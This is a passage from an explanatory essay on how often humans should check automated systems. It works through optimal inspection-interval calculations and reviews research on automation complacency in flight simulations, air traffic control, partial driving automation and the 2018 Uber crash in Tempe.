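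A short calculation with invented costs shows how far this reasoning applies. Suppose each check costs *c* dollars, including the value of other work the supervisor could have done. Failures start at an average rate of *r* per hour, and each unnoticed failure costs *L* dollars per hour. The supervisor checks every *T* hours.

Checking then costs *c*/*T* per hour. A failure is about equally likely to start at any time between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before the supervisor finds it, and costs *LT*/2. Multiplying by the failure rate gives an expected loss of *rLT*/2 per hour. The total is approximately:

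cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c* / *rL*)

If a check costs $5 and a failure costs $1,000 an hour, it is worth checking every hour when the system fails once per 100 hours, but only every 10 hours when it fails once per 10,000 hours. The table shows what happens when the interval fits the failure rate and when it does not.

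| True failure rate | Time between checks | Checking, per hour | Expected loss, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 hour | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 hour | $5.00 | $0.05 | $5.05 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10 hours | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 1 per 100 hours | 10 hours | $0.50 | $50.00 | $50.50 |

When the system is reliable, a supervisor who checks it every hour wastes about $4 an hour. In the last row, the true failure rate has returned to one per 100 hours, but the supervisor still checks only every 10 hours. The total cost is now about $50 an hour, compared with about $10 for hourly checks. In this example, checking too rarely wastes about $40 an hour, ten times as much as checking too often.

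The square root in the formula makes this explanation testable. Failures became 100 times rarer, but the best interval between checks became only 10 times longer. If an agency's records showed that its checks had also become 100 times rarer, a reasonable response to reliability could explain only part of the decline, unless checks had become more expensive or failures less harmful.

The formula assumes that every check detects any failure present and that repair is immediate. A fixed repair time would make every failure last longer, but it would not change the best interval, because checking more often does not shorten the repair. But if a check finds an existing failure only half the time, the average failure lasts one and a half intervals, and the best interval at the higher failure rate falls from an hour to about 35 minutes. Checking the status panel more often does not help detect a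 failure that never appears on it.

The formula also counts every hour of failure as equally harmful. At a junction where the queue keeps growing, the tenth hour does more harm than the first, so the risk from long gaps between checks is higher than the table shows.

### What a clean record proves

The best interval between checks depends on the true failure rate, which a supervisor can only estimate. Often the main evidence is that nothing has gone wrong lately, and this is weaker than it seems.

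If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of no failures in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). This probability falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is ln 20, or about 3. So *n* failure-free hours rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The next table combines this bound with the costs used above. Its last column gives the best interval for a cautious supervisor who assumes the highest rate that the record has not ruled out.

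| Continuous operation without a failure | Highest rate not excluded | Best interval at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours (12.5 days) | 1 per 100 hours | 1 hour |
| 720 hours (30 days) | 1 per 240 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8,760 hours (1 year) | 1 per 2,920 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 30,000 hours (3.4 years) | 1 per 10,000 hours | 10 hours |

Taken alone, a month without trouble justifies extending the interval between checks only from an hour to about an hour and a half, even though it might feel like proof that the system works. Justifying checks only every 10 hours would take more than three years of perfect operation. Supervisors can also reasonably use other evidence if they have it, such as bench tests or the record of the same equipment elsewhere.

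An agency can gather evidence of reliability faster by combining the records of many junctions. Together, a hundred junctions accumulate 30,000 hours of operation in less than two weeks. But the combined figure is an average, which can hide one bad junction. And if all hundred had clear weather for those two weeks, the agency has learned little about how their cameras work in fog.

The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. Three years of clean operation are weak evidence of how the controller will perform in the first week after major roadworks or a software update that changes how it behaves.

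People sometimes rely on much less evidence than this. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway line near Bessacarr, Doncaster, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site safely while trains were running, so they assumed they could do so again after lunch. At 95 per cent confidence, one safe walk rules out only a risk above 95 per cent per walk.

### How unnoticed failures increase trust

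A system's record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, and a supervisor who checks less will notice fewer of them. The calculation so far was based on the assumption that a clean record means no failures occurred.

Suppose each fault lasts one hour and then clears by itself, as mist on a camera lens might. Hourly checks catch every fault. A supervisor who checks every 10 hours catches about one in ten, so a system that fails once per 100 hours appears to fail once per 1,000. If the supervisor believes that figure, they have an apparent reason to check even less often, and they will then see even fewer faults.

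Muir and Moray's experiments suggest that when operators monitor a highly trusted controller less often, their trust can keep growing even though the controller occasionally fails, because they miss the failures. This differs from the slow adjustment that Lee and Moray measured, in which operators had seen the fault but took time to change their minds.

A permanent fault can escape notice in the same way if its effects come and go. In the earlier example of a detector that counts only half the vehicles, the queue disappears when traffic falls after the peak. An operator who checks at quiet times would find nothing wrong each time. The loop ends only when other evidence, such as a driver's complaint or an independent vehicle count, reveals the fault.

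### Can anyone be complacent without an optimal rate?

If checking less can be reasonable, a missed failure does not prove that the supervisor was complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design," as quoted by Aerossurance. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, says that on this view an observer is complacent only if they check something less often than is optimal, given what the system is doing at the time. It adds that the optimal rate is very difficult to define rigorously.

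The argument fits the calculation above. A supervisor who checks a very reliable system every 10 hours is following the best possible schedule, but will still find failures five hours late on average. An investigator who sees only the five-hour delay could easily call the supervisor complacent.

Investigators' use of the word "complacency" also deserves criticism. Aerossurance cites a complaint that a widely used system for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it. An analysis of accidents and incidents involving British track workers since 2005 found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance warns that some of those findings may reflect the use of a convenient label.

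Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard by modelling a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost than the model recommended. But this monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the participants' poor overall performance.

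That conclusion seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring deteriorated with experience, but the two studies measured different things. A person can divide their attention more efficiently and still become worse at spotting a rare failure.

Bagheri and Jamieson's model also shows how much an optimum depends on its assumptions. The best strategy in their simulation was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability makes a tenfold difference to the best interval in the calculation above. Anyone who judges a real supervisor against an optimum first has to defend a particular set of costs, and a traffic agency would have trouble agreeing on the cost of an hour's extra delay on a side street.

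Parasuraman and Manzey argue in their review that complacency is a repeatable effect with an identifiable cause. It appears under particular conditions, notably when manual tasks compete for attention, and affects experts too. Because they explain it by how people divide their attention, they can study it without assuming that the operator is careless. This answers Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming operators fairly well. It is weaker on whether a particular operator should have checked more, because it does not provide the optimal rate of checking.

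An experiment can partly avoid that problem by comparing similar amounts of failure in different patterns. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did this with 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published in 1993. The automation's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. People detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant.

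The alternating system's average reliability was between the two constant levels, so a supervisor who responded only to the average failure rate should have checked it at an intermediate rate. However, a more sophisticated supervisor might check a changeable system more often, because each check also shows whether its reliability has changed. The result is therefore evidence against the simple formula, but it doesn't show that people with the constant system checked too little.

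## How often do people miss automation failures in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people have missed between almost none and about two-thirds of an automated system's failures. Much of that variation depends on what else they had to do at the time, whether the automation's reliability stayed constant, and how many seconds the experimenters allowed for noticing a fault. Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they are much better evidence that people can monitor automation poorly than that their monitoring declines over months or years.

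### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Much of the evidence comes from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simple flight simulation that Comstock and Arnegard described in a 1990 report for NASA. It puts several tasks on one screen. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates change and a pump sometimes stops for a minute. In the monitoring task, they watch four temperature and pressure gauges. The pointers normally wander around the centre of the scale, and the participant has to press a key when one shifts away from it.

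Software can take over any of these tasks. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) automated the meters and left tracking and fuel to the participants. When the software detected a shifted pointer, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed one, the result was a small-scale silent failure, because a green "OK" light stayed on and only the pointer showed the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to respond before the pointer reset itself.

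Twenty-four adults, aged 19 to 43, each completed four half-hour sessions, with 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The software caught 14 of these (87.5 per cent) at high reliability and 9 (56.25 per cent) at low reliability, leaving two or seven for the participant to catch. Some participants had the same reliability level throughout, while for others it alternated from block to block. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown.

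This seems to be the first of the two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published a year later. Each of the 40 people in that paper took part in only one experiment, so the second, where the meters were the only task, would have had 16.

### Constant and changing reliability

The averages usually quoted from the 1993 paper are 33 per cent of automation failures detected when the automation's reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it changed. These figures fit the earlier report, in which participants with changing reliability caught more than 80 per cent of failures after the fourth block, while detection with constant reliability stayed low. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability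 changed or not.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. They did not expect people with constant 87.5 per cent reliability to do about as well as those with constant 56.25 per cent, but the two groups did not differ significantly. This second result is weak because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If the groups were equal in size, only about six people had each constant level, and those with the more reliable automation had just two failures to catch in each block.

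The ten-second limit also affects the percentages. Suppose a participant checks the meters at regular intervals of more than ten seconds and corrects every shifted pointer they see. Their chance of catching a failure is ten seconds divided by the interval, so they would catch 82 per cent of failures by checking about every 12 seconds, and 33 per cent by checking every 30 seconds. Checking a display twice a minute would be diligent in most control rooms, and would give an operator about 120 chances to notice a queue that lasted an hour at a junction.

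People with constant automation seem to have gained little by checking it less. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management, so those with changing automation caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at their other tasks. This partly answers the objection that the others were just dividing their attention sensibly, though they may have saved some effort that the task scores would not show.

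Participants may have detected fewer malfunctions with automation than in manual practice partly because they followed instructions. During practice, they did all three tasks by hand, gave them equal attention and detected most malfunctions. The experimenters then told them that the software would handle the meters and that they should focus on the other two tasks while still supervising the software. These instructions can't explain the difference in detection between constant and changing reliability, because everyone received the same ones.

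A low detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean that many faults go uncorrected, because the automation corrects most of them. The next table applies the quoted averages of 33 and 82 per cent to the reliability levels in the experiment.

| Automation | Corrected by the software | Corrected by the person | Not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 87.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 56.3% | 14.4% | 29.3% |
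| Alternating between the two | 71.9% | 23.1% | 5.1% |

By this estimate, the alternating software left the fewest faults uncorrected, although it was less reliable on average than the better of the constant versions. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise found that person and computer together did better when reliability varied. These results do not show that erratic equipment is safer, because a slightly more reliable constant version would reverse the order. If constant automation were more than about 92.4 per cent reliable, it would leave fewer faults than the alternating software's 5.1 per cent, even if the person still caught only a third of its failures.

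### The effect of other tasks

In an experiment with another 24 young adults, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one task at a time and measured how well people did the others by hand. Participants noticed meter faults faster when the software took over tracking or fuel management. Their accuracy also improved, but this gain fell just short of statistical significance and faded with practice. Lower workload therefore seems to help monitoring directly.

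The same experiment roughly measured how closely people follow a task they have handed over to software. While running a task, the software occasionally let the target drift, reacted late or left a pump running too long. Participants later reported noticing 50 per cent of these deviations in tracking, 40 per cent in monitoring and 25 per cent in fuel management. They had to remember the deviations until the end of a block and could not intervene, so these figures are not comparable with detection rates.

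An experiment with many failures may keep people more alert than a real system would. In Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed only once, and about half of the participants who had several tasks caught the failure. More of them caught it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. The same was true of participants who had only a simple monitoring task, but those who had only a complex one did equally well in both periods. Competition between tasks therefore can't fully explain the decline. Perhaps the simple task was too dull to hold people's attention.

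However, Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored less well when the monitoring required more thought. Their participants were also flying a simulated aircraft by hand, which may be why the complexity hurt their monitoring. This suggests that adding detail to the screens in a traffic control centre could make faults harder to spot when operators are already busy.

### A null result from air traffic control

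Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected a computer aid to make people less watchful but found little sign of it. Forty students spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft. One of their tasks was to notice when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that pointed out these pairs but missed two, one around the middle of the first half-hour and the other in the last 15 minutes. The other half had to find every pair themselves.

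| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| First pair the aid missed: detected by | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average detection time | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Second pair the aid missed: detected by | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average detection time | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

Students with the aid were significantly slower to find the first pair, but not the second. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to widen as people came to depend on the aid. Over the two hours, both groups began to miss pairs. Because students without the aid declined about as much, vigilance decrement explains the misses better than reliance on the computer does. If the experiment had included only the aided group, its decline would have looked like complacency.

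Twenty students in each group are too few to rule out a moderate effect. For the second pair, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the aided group's relative performance runs from 31 percentage points worse to 21 points better.

The conditions were also easier than in the flight simulation. The students had no continuous manual task to do while watching the radar, and the instructions stressed that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone thought the students may have taken this role seriously enough to stay attentive, and the two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness afterwards. The students also had 90 seconds to notice each pair. The aided group took an average of 28 seconds to respond to the first pair, which counted as a success here but would have counted as a miss in an experiment with a ten-second limit. The two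 sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to from the percentages alone.

### Air traffic controllers, pilots and drivers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers rather than students. The controllers worked in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. A reliable aid for predicting conflicts between aircraft improved their performance and reduced their workload. When the aid was imperfect, however, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

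Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it, which may explain why they missed it. This is more direct evidence than a missed failure alone, because it shows that the controllers sampled less of the information they needed. Metzger and Parasuraman's participants were experts at controlling traffic but presumably not at supervising this aid. An experienced signal engineer would be in a similar position in the first months with an adaptive system.

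The evidence on pilots is less direct. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Riley in which people corrected the position of a wandering marker while sorting characters into letters and numbers. They could leave the sorting to a computer, which was right either 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Students used it sparingly, from 35 per cent in normal conditions to 50 per cent under high workload, and did not use it less after it failed. In a follow-up experiment, one-third of pilots kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. Some may have noticed the errors but decided they were too busy to take over.

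In a 1999 simulator test of an automated highway, the system controlling the car's speed malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over to avoid getting far too close to another vehicle. Only 10 of the 20 drivers did so. With so few drivers, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Participants rated the emergency as the riskiest of the test's conditions, so some of those who did nothing may well have sensed the danger. They might have expected the system to recover, or not known that they were supposed to act. Supervisors can therefore fail to intervene even when they are paying attention, and a test that records only whether they intervened can't distinguish this from inattention.

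### First failures and individual differences

Evidence is mixed on whether people are worst at detecting the first failure, when they have no reason to expect it, and watch more closely afterwards. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, the aid slowed students significantly only on the first pair it missed, which fits this pattern. But the second failure came more than an hour later, when the unaided students had also slowed down, so fatigue could have hidden any remaining effect of the aid.

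The flight simulation gives clearer evidence against it. By the time the automation broke down completely, participants with constant reliability had encountered between 20 and 70 failures and were still detecting few of them. They improved once the automation stopped altogether, but never caught up with participants who had experienced changing reliability. Encountering many failures evidently isn't enough to make people watchful, which is relevant to training that deliberately exposes operators to failures. Participants may have learned little from many of these failures because they never noticed them.

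People differ a great deal in how well they monitor automation, but it is hard to predict who will do it poorly. Gawron reports a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored above the median on a complacency questionnaire did worse at both monitoring the automation and tracking. This contradicts the 1993 result described earlier, in which high scorers detected more failures.

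Prinzel and colleagues' results also cast doubt on what the questionnaire measures. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with scores on one about proneness to boredom. People who are generally absent-minded would probably do worse at both monitoring and tracking, whatever they thought of automation. An agency that used such a questionnaire to choose supervisors could easily reject the wrong people.

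### Meta-analyses since 2010

Meta-analyses help with the small samples, although the available ones measure somewhat different things. One from 2014 pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to summarise how each outcome changed as the automation did more of the work. Routine performance improved (0.51), but people's awareness of the situation declined (−0.29), as did their performance when the automation failed completely and they had to do the task by hand again (−0.34).

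The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An adaptive controller selects actions by definition, and Google's cooling software already did so when it only recommended settings. But performance after a breakdown depends on manual skill as well as on noticing the breakdown, so the correlation of −0.34 is not a measure of missed failures. Results also varied between experiments, and some found no trade-off.

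*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, came closer to measuring monitoring itself. Its meta-analysis covered experiments with aids that either raise an alarm or stay silent, and recorded whether people accepted the aid's judgement blindly or checked it against other information. When a larger proportion of an aid's silences were correct (a higher negative predictive value), people relied on silence more (a regression coefficient of 0.89) and cross-checked it less (−0.90).

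The corresponding coefficients for alarms were 0.74 and −0.52. People's checking therefore seemed to respond more strongly to the quality of silences than to that of alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Silence matters more for infrastructure, because operators see a status panel without alarms for most of a shift.

This pooled result is better evidence about the effect of reliability than the two small groups in the 1992 experiment, and it agrees with Bailey and Scerbo's finding. However, Schuler's figures measure how often people checked, but don't show whether that was too little.

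Schuler's own experiment suggests that people can adjust their checking quite well under favourable conditions. Its 125 participants looked for threats in images with an automated aid while doing a tracking task. They learned the result of each trial, feedback that a traffic operator rarely gets, and gradually moved towards the response strategy that Schuler had calculated as optimal. In further experiments, participants accepted detecting threats somewhat less accurately so that they could give more attention to tracking.

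The newest of these meta-analyses, *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial driving automation was on. This finding, too, is about attention and does not give a rate of missed failures.

### Applying the results to real infrastructure

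The failure rates in most of these experiments were far higher than any agency would accept. Even at "high" reliability, the flight-simulation software failed 12 times an hour, so a participant faced 20 failures in the first 100 minutes. A controller that failed once per 100 hours would take 2,000 hours, about a full-time working year, to fail that many times. Even Thackray and Touchstone's aid failed once an hour on average. Since people check automation less as it becomes more reliable, these experiments may well underestimate how many of a real system's failures a supervisor would miss if the faults were equally brief.

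A participant can miss a ten-second fault by looking elsewhere, but most infrastructure faults last longer. A detector that undercounts for weeks gives the operator, the engineer and the public many chances to notice. However, participants watching four meters know what a shifted pointer looks like, while a slowly growing queue is harder to recognise. The 33 per cent figure is therefore not a usable estimate for a control room. The comparisons between conditions probably apply there better than the percentages do, particularly the finding that people monitor automation worse when they have other tasks to do.

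The experiments with a fast, demanding second task are perhaps most like driving or flying. An operator in a traffic centre can often delay a check for a minute without harm, and an engineer reviewing last month's records can delay it for a day. Laboratory participants also know they are being tested, which probably makes them more careful than people at work, but the lack of serious consequences for mistakes probably makes them less so. The net effect is hard to guess.

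The results are even weaker as evidence of decline. Molloy and Parasuraman compared performance at the beginning and end of half an hour, and Thackray and Touchstone did the same over two hours. Declines over such short periods could disappear after a break. In the 1992 flight simulation, detection among people with constant automation was low early on and stayed low over the four sessions. The gap between the groups grew as those with changing automation improved.

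Bailey and Scerbo's experiment is the closest to a test of long-term decline, because monitoring deteriorated with experience over three sessions. This is harder to attribute to fatigue than a decline within one session. But the decline could reflect people settling into a new task, and it might level off in a fourth session. Thackray and Touchstone thought a definitive answer might require lengthy field studies, in which researchers introduce occasional failures while people work under real or highly realistic conditions.

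## Do drivers watch less as they get used to partial automation?

Some drivers watch the road less as they get used to partial automation, at least over their first month with a car. Researchers can film the same person through weeks of ordinary driving, which is closer than a laboratory session to the long field study that Thackray and Touchstone had in mind. Several of the most useful studies are by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These studies all have small samples, and some of the most striking increases in inattention are based on very little driving.

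### The first Volvo study and its correction

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. It also had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that also steers to keep the car in its lane and requires the driver to hold the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

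The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. With cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often. This suggests that automating the steering affects disengagement more than automating the speed does.

According to a correction at the top of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten drivers of a Volvo with Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to be disengaged after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. These figures replace those in the original announcement, which covered 20 drivers, ten in the Volvo and ten in a Range Rover Evoque, and said that disengagement with Pilot Assist more than doubled over the month. The researchers found errors in their coding of the Volvo video and recoded all of it. They dropped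 the Evoque drivers because nobody had validated that footage in the same way.

The figure of 17 may belong to a different comparison. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again. The odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were 9.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two. In the last two weeks, the odds were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. Both multiples are large partly because the rates they start from are low, and these drivers had both hands off for only 0.5 per cent of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2 per cent later.

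### Three groups of Volvo drivers

The 2024 study added 19 drivers to the original ten. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the 29 drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after an update that kept the automatic steering engaged more continuously, and group C drove after another that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more insistent.

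The next table shows the share of time on major highways that drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
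| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. Group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the beginning.

The large increases in groups A and B rely on little data from the last two weeks, when these 20 people together used Pilot Assist for only 1.6 hours, or about five minutes each. Almost all of group B's distraction in that period came from tasks like eating and grooming, which took up about nine minutes. One or two people having breakfast on the way to work could account for much of that. The confidence intervals are therefore wide. In group B, the odds of distraction rose by a factor of 4.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 15.8. In group A, they rose by a factor of 3.3, but the interval runs from just under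 1 to 11.2, so the increase is not quite statistically significant.

Familiarity with the car probably explains part of the increase in group A, because those drivers' odds of distraction rose in manual driving too, by 39 per cent. Dividing the increase with Pilot Assist by the increase in manual driving leaves a factor of about 2.4 that is specific to Pilot Assist. Drivers may also have become less careful once they forgot about the cameras.

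The mix of drivers using Pilot Assist may also have changed. All three groups used it less in the second half of the month, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that some people tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If so, the remaining use came mostly from people who liked it, and average distraction could have risen even if no individual's behaviour changed.

Group C provides most of the evidence, about 26 of the 31.5 hours of Pilot Assist driving. Its drivers were often distracted, but their level of distraction stayed steady, which fits the claim that people monitor automation poorly better than the claim that their monitoring declines. They may have adapted within their first few trips, too quickly for a comparison of two-week periods to detect. But they also differed from the other groups in ways unrelated to the software. The researchers recruited frequent highway drivers for group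 C, and the training emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, whereas earlier participants had heard more about its limits. Group C also held a phone for 9 per cent of all driving time, compared with 1.9 per cent in group A and 0.8 per cent in group B.

None of these figures directly measures whether drivers were watching the road, because a driver may be looking straight ahead while eating, or thinking about work with both hands on the wheel.

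### How Tesla drivers adapted to attention reminders

A car's attention reminders depend on the same kind of indirect evidence. For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over a month, the participants drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on.

At the time, Autopilot used a sensor to measure turning force on the steering wheel. When the force was too low, the central screen showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, a tone sounded within about 15 seconds. If the driver still did not respond, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

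| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

First-stage reminders became 26 per cent more frequent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had evidently learned how long they could ignore the system and what response it required. Although first-stage reminders became shorter, their greater frequency increased the total time they were on the screen from about 15 minutes per 1,000 miles to about 17.

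Drivers could end a reminder sooner without paying more attention to the road, by turning the wheel slightly or moving a small dial on it. They used the dial for 14 per cent of the reminders, and a knee or another part of the body for 3 per cent.

Drivers also did not get their hands back on the wheel any sooner. The timing in the last row covers only reminders that began with both hands off the wheel. About half of the first-stage reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough. Reminders may therefore have become shorter largely because drivers learned to nudge the wheel earlier. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

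Mueller and colleagues also coded what drivers did during each reminder and for ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

The glance data are less clear. The share of time drivers spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but the share spent looking at the central screen fell by 8, so the share spent looking at the road probably changed little. The drivers may have stopped studying an unfamiliar display and started looking at their phones, which is a worse reason to look away.

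The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56 per cent during it and 74 per cent afterwards. Most of the drop during the reminder came from drivers looking at the screen that displayed it.

The drop in escalations is probably an improvement, since it means fewer long periods without a response. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that longer lapses of attention carry a greater risk of a crash, but adds that short lapses may become so frequent that the attentive periods between them are of little use. The study did not measure crash risk, so it can't show which effect was larger.

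The study's data on attention were also limited. If the cars averaged 60 miles an hour, the coded periods covered at most about an eighth of the driving with Autopilot, and all of them were close to a reminder. About a third of the first-stage reminders had no usable glance data, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out. Four weeks may also be too short to show how people behave once their habits have settled.

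### Evidence that drivers remain vigilant

MIT's *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reached the more reassuring conclusion that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", which roughly means that they anticipated or responded to trouble in time, wherever they had been looking beforehand. The drivers in its sample travelled 34.8 per cent of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them.

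*MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of them and responded quickly in another 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other", and there were no late or missed responses. If the sample were representative, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for failure-free records would rule out a rate of late or missed responses above about one in 2,900.

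However, the researchers chose moments when Autopilot had been disengaged. A driver who missed a problem would often have left the system on, so the sample would have omitted that failure. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* also argued that the study fell well short of disproving the safety concerns about Autopilot. The breakdown also pools all the situations, so it doesn't show whether vigilance fell with experience.

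Electrek reported that a later analysis of MIT's driving data found that drivers paid noticeably less attention with Autopilot on. Both results could be true. Reagan and colleagues cite research showing that drivers tend to take up other tasks when they see no threat ahead. This works well when drivers can see a busy junction coming, but poorly when a stopped car appears on an empty highway.

McDonnell and colleagues, whose work Reagan and colleagues also describe, provide stronger contrary evidence on change over time. They tested people before and after six weeks of driving cars with partial automation. At first, workload was about the same with the system as without it. After six weeks, it was higher with the system, the opposite of what one would expect if drivers had stopped supervising. Yet on simple stretches of interstate, workload with the system had fallen since the first test.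 Perhaps drivers relaxed where the road was easy and worked harder where they expected the automation to perform poorly.

Experience can also correct misunderstandings. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. One in four wrongly believed that the system would steer the car back if it left its lane, and 80 per cent missed the first flashing-light warning to take over. In a 2019 test of Ford's own system, 60 per cent had the same false belief about steering. Ford said that novices improved quickly and nearly all understood the critical features after one session. A failure to act may therefore come from a new driver's misunderstanding of their role as well as from an experienced driver's inattention.

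### The Uber crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike partial automation, the software Uber was testing was meant to do all the driving, but the company employed a person to sit behind the wheel, monitor the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that the operator had failed to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. The board also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, oversight of its operators and measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators, but managers seldom reviewed the footage.

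If managers had regularly sampled the footage, they would have had records of how well operators were watching and whether their attention declined over months of testing. Without such records, the crash shows only that one operator was not watching that night and that her employer had little means of finding out.

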